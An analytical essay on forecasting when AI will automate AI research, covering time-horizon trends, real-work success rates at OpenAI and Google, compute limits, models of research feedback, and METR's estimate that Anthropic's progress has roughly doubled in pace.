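| Inputs drawn independently | February 2027 | April 2028 | March 2030 |
| Long doubling times tend to come with long targets | January 2027 | April 2028 | September 2030 |

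In the first row, the range runs from 14 months before the median to 22 months after it. The late tail is longer because the simulation multiplies the inputs. For a target 28 months away, halving the doubling time moves the date 14 months earlier, while doubling it moves the date 28 months later. A slow trend combined with a distant target gives a very late date, but no combination can give a date before the doublings begin.

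When a forecast has several stages, subtracting one median date from another can overstate the usual wait between them. Ryan Greenblatt gives an example in an appendix to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about three and a half years after his median date for AI that contributes more to AI research than all the human researchers do. But if the earlier milestone arrives before 2035, his median wait for the later one is only about 1.75 years. The gap between the median dates is longer because each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and these possible delays add up and push the later median out.

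The second row of the table uses a correlation of 0.5 between the doubling time and the target, because errors in the two are likely to be related. If METR's tasks are much easier than real research, an agent will need a longer horizon on those tasks before it can do the research, and its horizon on real research may also be growing more slowly than the benchmark suggests. Both errors make the date later. Independent draws often combine a slow trend with a near target, and the two partly cancel. The correlation makes such combinations rarer, which widens the range from 36 months to 44. A forecaster who treats related errors as independent will be too confident, even with the right range for each input.

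In the simulation, knowing Mythos Preview's horizon exactly would narrow the first row's range by only a month or two. The remaining uncertainty comes about equally from the doubling time and the target.

None of this accounts for uncertainty about which event is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that framing the question differently can shift the dates experts give in surveys by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone is defined the same way.

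### How horizons differ by kind of task

An agent's horizon depends on the kind of work. Greenblatt estimates that on 1 March 2026 publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. The estimate assumes good scaffolding and a budget, including any experiments, of about what a person would cost for the same work. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Greenblatt puts the usual gap between horizons on such tasks and on METR's tasks at about 20-fold and considers more than 100-fold plausible. He had previously expected about fourfold. A 20-fold gap is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of progress.

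His explanation is that an agent can write tests for such a task and then keep changing its program until it passes them. Because these tasks are easy to check, companies can also train models on them.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent one to two hours writing instructions, some of them reusable, and got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. Code quality was low in both projects.

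He predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. He thinks success rates mostly reflect differences between tasks, and only partly luck on any one task, so a 50% horizon of a year means that agents can do about half of year-long tasks. To reach 90%, they would also have to do most of the tasks that suit them badly. For example, software is harder to build in small tested steps if it runs many processes at once or depends on difficult algorithms.

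His agents also had weaknesses that more attempts could only partly correct. They chose priorities badly and tended to stop before trying any serious improvement, so he had to remind them to continue. *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that requiring high reliability can also shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold on METR's more varied tasks. A tenfold reduction is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months.

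Little of today's AI research is both easy to check and possible without new ideas. Greenblatt puts writing fast code for a precisely specified architecture, building simple internal tools and running some cheap experiments in this category. Most other research requires either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and how to interpret the results. He also gave his agents a hard AI research task with an easily checked result, on a system that people had already optimised well. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months on the software projects. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or deciding which to pursue.

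Judgement may also be improving more slowly. Greenblatt thinks it comes mostly from pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a very large body of text, except in fields where companies have done a lot of reinforcement learning. Progress in pretraining is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If horizons on work that depends on judgement grew at that rate, they would double every 8 to 12 months instead of every four. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

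To date self-direction, a forecaster has to take the present horizon, the doubling time and the target from the same kind of task. Agents may already have passed a one-month target on easily checked software, but that work is least like choosing a research direction. Nobody has a long series of measurements for research judgement.

### Success rates on real work at AI companies

In November 2026 Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared benchmark projections with data on how agents perform inside AI companies. According to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projected task lengths were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, which implies about nine hours and six hours. If task length doubles every four months, those gaps equal 20 and 21 months of progress.

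The projections use a rule of thumb instead of METR measurements. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points in the ECI goes with one doubling of the 80% horizon. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's own capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch's by 14 points a year since late 2024. Under the rule, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch's. The projections therefore agree with METR's recent trend, but they assume that the rule still holds for models too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

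OpenAI measured success very differently from METR. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier review researchers' sessions with coding agents, judge whether each task had succeeded and sort the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out cases with an uncertain outcome. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November update, which uses a revised method, gives the share that agents completed on their own. These are the figures for the two longest groups it describes:

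| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The success rates are OpenAI's. The horizons come from fitting a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, to each month's two rates, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks in either group. October's 16 minutes happens to equal Naam's figure, although he raised his to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

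Even so, the calculation may explain why forecasters can read the same data differently. The fitted 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend. The fitted 80% horizon doubled only about every 19 months, which fits Naam's claim that it grew far more slowly than forecasts predicted. Agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but the fitted curve became flatter, so reliability on short tasks improved little.

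These rates give very different dates for a distant target. A work month is 9.3 doublings above 16 minutes. Starting from October 2026, the 80% horizon on internal work would reach it in late 2029 at a four-month doubling time, around September 2030 at five months, and in 2041 at 19 months. The last date deserves little weight because it extends seven months of change over more than fourteen years, but it shows how far a forecast can move if benchmark and real-work horizons grow at different rates.

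Part of the gap in levels probably comes from how METR and OpenAI define task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long someone who knows the project would take, the same task would count as much shorter. In METR's small test on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Dividing OpenAI's 33-fold gap by those numbers would reduce it to 2- to 7-fold.

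OpenAI's tasks also change from month to month, because researchers choose what to give the agents. Researchers might avoid tasks they expect to fail, or hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. TechRadar reports that success rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A shift from communication to building infrastructure would therefore lower the average even if the agents stayed the same.

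Failure also means something different in METR's tests than in real work. In the tests, an agent fails if its final result is wrong. At work, a researcher may interrupt an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, so the agent can't correct itself and the task doesn't count as autonomous. These interruptions make real work look harder, but often the agent did need help.

The levels of the two sets of horizons therefore can't be compared without a conversion that nobody has measured well. OpenAI's growth rates are more useful to a forecaster because some of these differences stay the same over time, though delegation changes. The Google data cover only one period, so they give no growth rate.

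Forecasters had expected AI time horizons to be shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned of this gap, and Lifland's target in that forecast made a 20-fold allowance for it by equating six months of real work with ten years on METR-like tasks. Raising the allowance to 33-fold or 41-fold would delay his date by only three or four months, provided the gap stays constant. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that horizons on typical internal tasks were only two to three times shorter than METR's, with no sign of rapid change. OpenAI's March figures suggest the gap was larger even then, since METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 times the fitted 51 minutes, although this compares models from different companies.

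In November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates in the opposite direction to Naam. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had gone from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland was responding to METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic, which Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict. A company could speed up by running many agents on short tasks even if the longest task each agent can reliably finish hardly changes. According to Infobae, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Naam's data are a stronger challenge to forecasts that convert a benchmark horizon into the date when agents can work without supervision.

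### What could slow the trend

Time horizons have grown alongside a very large increase in compute, which may not last. Greenblatt expects compute growth to begin slowing within about three years, either because factories can't produce enough hardware or because investment can't keep rising so fast. He already sees some signs of a shortage of memory chips. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* cites Epoch AI research on bottlenecks that might slow compute growth around 2030.

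How much this would lengthen the doubling time depends on whether better algorithms also need more compute. Genewein and colleagues combine growth of 1.5 times a year from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms. If investment stops growing but algorithms keep improving as before, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold. A four-month doubling time then becomes 6.4 months, assuming that each doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute, the doubling time becomes 13 months.

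There are reasons to take the second, more pessimistic case seriously. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and the large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from methods that save more compute at larger scales. OpenAI says its researchers ran more experiments as they used agents more, but also that its available compute had grown significantly. It expects compute to become a more important limit once agents remove other bottlenecks.

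Adding a slowdown to the simulation would push its latest dates back but hardly change its earliest ones. If the doubling time were four months and then doubled in March 2029, the 50% horizon would already have passed one work year, and it would reach ten work years only five months later than without the slowdown. If the doubling time were seven months before it doubled, the horizon would reach one work year 13 months later and ten work years three years later. The next few doublings could even come faster, since Greenblatt also expected a substantial increase in training compute during 2026.

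Longer tasks also cost more to run. If an agent's cost doubles whenever the length of the task doubles, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. If its cost triples, the agent becomes 50% more expensive relative to a person with each doubling. An agent that starts at a tenth of the human cost would then cost as much as the person after 5.7 doublings, or 23 months at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. Longer horizons would still be possible after that, but companies would have less reason to pay for them. Falling prices could prevent this. If running costs fell by a third every four months, they would exactly cancel the increase.

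Whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people is a separate question from how long a task they can complete. Greenblatt thinks some of the progress in 2025 came from spending more on each task relative to the cost of hiring a person, which can't continue indefinitely. If a benchmark horizon rises because the agent's budget rises, the trend is misleading if real users won't spend that much.

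Spending on agents inside OpenAI has grown. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. Researchers were also running more agents at once, so these totals don't show that each task had become more expensive, only that the company was willing to spend heavily. At the October rate, the median researcher would use about $600,000 of agent time over 250 working days.

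Training could become the tighter limit. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, so a task that costs $10,000 per attempt would cost $10 million for a thousand attempts. Greenblatt thinks companies generally can't afford to train agents with as many resources as they will use in real projects. He adds that skills may carry over from cheaper tasks, which would let companies avoid most of the expense. Architecture research is a hard case for such transfer, because the experiments that confirm a result need a lot of compute and an agent has to learn when they are worth running.

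A fall in investment would both slow compute growth and shrink the budgets for long agent runs. A simulation that includes the two should sample them as correlated variables, because treating them as independent would underestimate the probability of very late dates.

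## Modelling how AI's help with research brings the date forward

AI already helps companies build their next models. A straight extrapolation of the time horizon leaves out any future increase in that help, so the date it gives may be too late. But the trend for 2025 and 2026 already includes the help agents gave in those years, so a forecaster who multiplies that trend by today's speed-up counts that help twice.

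Suppose two years of progress remain at the old pace, from before AI contributed much. The pace is now 1.5 times as fast and doubles every year. The progress made after t years is

1.5 × (2<sup>t</sup> − 1) / ln 2,

which reaches two years' worth when t is 0.94, or about 11 months. Other assumptions give different waits:

| Assumption | Wait |
|---|---|
| The pace returns to the old level | 24 months |
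| The pace stays at 1.5 times the old level | 16 months |
| The pace starts at 1.5 and doubles yearly | 11 months |
| Only AI's contribution, the extra 0.5, doubles yearly | 14 months |
| The two years were measured at today's pace, so three remain at the old one | 15 months |
| Ten years remain at the old pace instead of two | 30 months |

All but the first two rows assume some form of yearly doubling, which shortens the waits and makes them depend less on how much progress remains. For example, ten years' worth of progress takes less than three times as long as two years' worth. The 11-month answer also requires that the two-year estimate is right, that AI speeds up progress in the particular skills still missing, and that compute doesn't hold back the extra research.

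Double counting would make a 15-month wait look like 11 months. The AI Futures Project found a related error in its own model. Until August 2026, its code treated current progress as if people alone had produced it. The model therefore underestimated how fast effective compute was growing and how much of it each gain in the time horizon required. Its simulated growth did include AI's help, so it reached the target too early.

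### What limits the gain from automation

Imagine a research project that takes 100 hours, of which 80 go to coding and analysis and 20 to deciding what to try. If AI does the 80 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours and the speed-up is 3.6x. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 4.8x. Even if the work took no time at all, the remaining 20 hours would limit the speed-up to 5x. This is Amdahl's law:

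speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s),

where f is the automated share of the work and s is how much faster AI does it.

The same limit applies to the algorithms themselves. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training. Cutting one process's compute use to a tenth improves overall efficiency by 1.8x, and cutting it to zero only doubles efficiency. Tom Cunningham and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this limit is likely to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of training until another part limits progress. They expect bigger gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, than in architecture design, where it takes many.

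Amdahl's law assumes that researchers can't make up for the slow step by doing more of the others. But they might run many more experiments and choose them less carefully. A standard formula for partial substitution, with the setting the AI Futures Project uses for coding tasks, raises the limit on the speedup at 80% automation from 5x to 11x.

A model of research progress also has to include compute and the difficulty of finding further improvements. In Thomas Kwa's model for METR, software efficiency grows at the rate

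(L/(1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>−β</sup>.

- L is human labour, and L/(1 − f) is effective labour.
- C is compute.
- S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute.
- α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute add to research.
- β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Kwa guesses that labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. If labour's weight is 23.5%, the midpoint, and the weights add up to one, ten times as much effective labour speeds up software progress by only 1.7x with the same compute. The next table compares his formula, known as Cobb–Douglas, with one in which labour and compute are slight complements, meaning that a shortage of one reduces the value of the other. The second column of results uses the same weights and the AI Futures Model's median setting for how complementary labour and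 compute are (−0.15).

| Effective labour multiplied by | Research output, Cobb–Douglas | Research output, slight complements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| 100 | 3.0x | 2.3x |
| 1,000 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.0x |

The formulas give similar results for modest amounts of automation and very different ones for extreme amounts. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt, which compared changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training that didn't go directly into products. Experiments therefore already take up most of the compute, so a company can't greatly expand them by cutting back on final training runs.

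Counting every running copy of an agent as a full extra worker would also overstate effective labour. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that additional agents let a company solve many problems faster but add much less to its ability to solve harder ones. He acknowledges that there is little experimental evidence.

Better research taste can ease the shortage of compute by raising the value of each experiment. If taste improves enough that each experiment yields four times as much, research output quadruples, whereas four times as much labour with the same taste would raise output by only 1.4x.

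Diminishing returns work against this speedup. Kwa lets β, which sets how quickly returns diminish, range from 0.3 to 1. After software efficiency has risen tenfold, keeping it growing at the same rate takes twice as much research effort if β is 0.3, 4.5 times as much at 0.65, and ten times as much at 1.

### From coding to research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines these parts in a simulation that the group runs many times with different inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version. Some of the ideas came from an earlier model by Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought. That model split research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Davidson based the requirement for full automation on comparisons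 with the human brain, whereas the AI Futures Model uses benchmark trends.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder:

1. The model relates METR's time horizon to effective compute and extends the trend to the horizon that the forecaster assumes an Automated Coder needs. This gives the effective compute required.
2. It simulates the growth of compute and human labour, which may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment or recruitment.
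3. As AI automates more coding, companies can carry out experiments faster, which improves software efficiency and so adds to effective compute.
4. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when compute for experiments is limited, how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automated, and how fast that taste improves. In the August 2026 version, a top human researcher's taste yields about four times as much from each experiment as a median researcher's, so an AI that had only median taste when it automated coding would need a roughly fourfold improvement to reach the milestone.

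This version gave later dates than the group's *AI 2027* model, mainly because it used a lower estimate of the speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. Eli Lifland then added about a year and a half to the median date his settings produced, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

The group revised the first stage in August 2026 because the time horizon was a weak basis for the requirement. The new version also uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simplified calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

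wait = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Subtracting one removes the work that engineers could do without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives

- 25 months if the requirement is 32x, the full model's median,
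- 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic staff, and
- 44 months if the present uplift is only 1.04x, roughly his lower bound.

Uplift is a better basis for the forecast than the time horizon because the required level is much less uncertain. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months, while estimates of the necessary time horizon range from a month to ten years. The main weakness of using uplift is the estimate of its present level, which relies heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

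The revised model can also use the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is a less direct basis because it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for customers.

Each forecaster takes their own weighted average of the three methods, with uplift weighted most heavily. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three, which gave him some confidence. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

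In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given this less than a 4% chance. They kept the model but discarded every simulation that didn't match the observation. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the arrival date moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x was slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

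Filtering simulations in this way is sound if the model is right and only its inputs were uncertain. But an observation this unlikely under the model is also a reason to suspect its structure, and if the structure is wrong, the simulations that happened to match may be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation, put the same milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028.

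### If every doubling stays equally hard

The December version also depends heavily on whether later doublings of the time horizon get easier. One input, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much effective compute each doubling takes compared with the one before, so a value of 1 means every doubling is equally hard.

Kwa reports in a note for METR that this factor alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note dates from February 2026, so the range applies to the December version, not the August one, which gives most weight to uplift. Kwa doesn't state which values produce the two dates, so 2049 isn't necessarily the result for a factor of exactly 1. But if doublings don't get easier, the Automated Coder arrives later, because AI needs much more effective compute to reach a long target horizon, and the model projects slower compute growth by then.

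Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor precisely, and that rough estimates of uplift would give a narrower range of dates. The AI Futures Project moved towards this approach six months later.

### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and less sensitive to the time horizon. His has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and he built and described it in about 15 hours. It doesn't use time horizons or treat research taste as a separate skill. Instead, the automated share of AI research rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

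f = σ((ln(C × S) − ln E) / k).

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, σ is the logistic function, and k sets how slowly automation spreads. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e<sup>k</sup>, which is between 4.5 and 67 over Kwa's range for k.

He made three deliberately conservative assumptions: capability growth doesn't become superexponential by itself, AI never reaches 100% automation, and progress on automated tasks can't make up for slow progress on the others. The Cobb–Douglas formula for labour and compute, by contrast, pushes the forecast earlier. His median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in one passage of the note and mid-2032 in another.

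At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026 and needs about 2 million times as much effective compute to do 99%. Compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If that rate continued, AI would reach 99% in September 2031. Solving the full equations with the same midpoints gives a later date, early 2033, because growth in compute and human labour slows after 2029 and automation doesn't fully make up for the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements.

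If AI's contribution had stopped growing in January 2026, the equations would give a date about nine months later. AI's growing help brings the date forward in this model, but the other changes delay it by more. The effect is small because labour has a low weight and the model does not include a separate gain from research taste.

The model's present pace is also open to question. At these midpoints, software progress slows slightly during 2026, from fivefold to a little over fourfold a year. METR instead estimates a 1.9x speed-up at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A forecaster who accepts that result would have to give labour more weight, assume more automation today or add research taste, any of which would bring the date forward.

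Kwa and the AI Futures forecasters disagree about some assumptions, including where the curve for automated coding levels off. In the AI Futures Model it levels off at 105%, so that AI reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The forecasters went above 100% because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding that people do better than AI, which they consider unrealistic.

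Kwa also asked Lifland why his group hadn't used Cobb–Douglas, since the group's range of plausible values includes it. Lifland replied that the formula implausibly implies infinite progress from infinite compute, even with a fixed amount of labour. Kwa thinks this may not be so implausible, because unlimited compute might let developers quickly find algorithms that would otherwise take billions of years. He adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period, so the choice of formula hardly affects the results. At 100-fold, the two formulas in the table of research output give 3.0x and 2.3x. This difference matters little for the date of automation, but it could matter much more for the speed of progress afterwards, when AI labour might grow far beyond that range.

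The parameters k and β delay 99% automation most. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and Kwa found that only a high β combined with slow automation would push it past 2036. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. But he points out that no one can properly test this against the past, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

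### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The date when AI automates research is separate from the speed of progress after that. Automation could arrive soon and bring a burst of progress that fades as ideas get harder to find, or arrive late and start progress that keeps accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up even though human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their condition for it uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three is greater than one:

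- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort over the long run
- how much research effort rises with AI capabilities
- how much AI capabilities rise with algorithmic efficiency

A forecaster can estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that include 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale for the first stage of training and tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort grows about threefold a year, close to the recent growth in both staff and chips, the return is 0.8 with the lower estimate and 2.1 with the higher one. Doubling research effort would then multiply efficiency by less than two in the first case and by more than four in the second. The forum post *the software intelligence explosion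 debate needs experiments* treats this return as the central parameter for what happens after automation.

Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculate that each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to be self-sustaining. Based on engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, although they see signs that the gain per point is rising. At the recent pace of around 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point would make research 3.6 times as productive after a year, while a 15% gain would make it eight times as productive.

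Later reports from Anthropic fit the lower number. The Indian Express reports that staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If their uplift was close to 1x a year earlier, and the year since then brought two years' worth of progress, or about 28 ECI points, each point raised productivity by 9%. This calculation relies on self-reports and treats Anthropic's index as if it used the same scale as Epoch's.

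Naam calculated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 times. Naam expects rapid progress, but thinks runaway progress would need a major conceptual breakthrough because every step of AI research faces diminishing returns. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a separate economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

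Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still bring automation forward. If its strength is a fraction p of the level needed, it eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − p), provided that human labour and other outside inputs keep growing steadily. On Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, p is about 0.6 and the multiplier is 2.5. If Naam's ratio measures the same thing, p is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the multiplier is at most 1.25. So the size of the shortfall affects the date of automation, even if both analyses are right that the feedback can't yet sustain itself.

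In November, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assessed what METR's findings at Anthropic mean for each of these questions. He made a strong update towards earlier automation, since AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised and was improving faster. His update towards progress that keeps accelerating after automation was only moderate. He broke the feedback into three steps:

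| Step | What the METR report changed for Davidson |
|---|---|
| More capable models provide more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger, though a later shortage of compute could still limit it |
| More research effort produces more capable models | Somewhat stronger |

Davidson considers compute the main remaining doubt. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. This doesn't test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, as in the slight-complements column of the table of research output. It also doesn't rule out that progress depends on algorithms that only help at larger scale. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the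 next 12 months, but he notes that METR wasn't confident and that Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

Davidson concludes that progress may or may not accelerate once AI research is automated, and is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that it will. An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, gave about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration. Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't keep accelerating.

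The time each round of improvement takes also limits how fast AI can advance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of a round rapidly approaches zero. Adding the time needed to train a new AI system with improved algorithms made very fast growth after automation less likely in the AI Futures Project's August model. If training takes three months, a company can complete at most four rounds a year, however quickly its agents find better architectures.

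## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Any model of how AI feeds back into its own development needs a starting value for how much AI speeds up research today. Estimates for Anthropic in 2026 range from 12x, based on employees' ratings of their own productivity, to 1.9x, based on METR's measurement of how quickly the company's models were improving. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

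### Four speed-ups that are easy to confuse

- Code written is the number of lines that people and their agents add to the company's software.
- A worker's uplift is how much more useful work one researcher gets done than she would without AI.
- A research organisation's uplift is how much more research the whole company produces with the compute it has.
- The pace of progress is how fast model capabilities improve, compared with an earlier period.

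An example using the values in Kwa's model shows how a large gain shrinks from one quantity to the next. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding is half of a researcher's job, that the new code is as useful as the old, and that she still divides her time in the same way. Her output rises by 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8x. The company has no more compute for experiments than it would have had anyway, so with a labour weight of 23.5% its research output rises by 2.8<sup>0.235</sup>, or 1.28x. At Kwa's growth rates, better software accounts for about 63% of the growth in effective compute, and extra compute supplies the rest. The pace of progress therefore rises only to

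1 + 0.63 × 0.28 ≈ 1.2x.

The same calculation gives a pace of 1.5x for an uplift of 12x per worker. The pace is 1.2x if the weight of labour is 12%, the low end of Kwa's range, and 1.9x if it is 35%, the high end.

The pace can also rise while the other three stay the same. A company that started training with far more compute would improve its models faster even if nobody wrote more code or had better ideas. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7x is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7x as productive. In the example, employees who were 1.7x as productive would speed up progress by only about 8%.

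### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and training compute spending. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

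METR measured Anthropic's progress with the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025 onwards, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Considering this result along with everything else they had seen, most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which assumes that one particular analysis is correct. METR had reason to expect a smaller effect, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so a company would probably need a remarkable increase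 in some other input to speed up this much.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

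ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The omission makes forecasting harder, because evidence about which parts of training had sped up would help forecasters judge whether the gain will last and whether other companies can expect the same.

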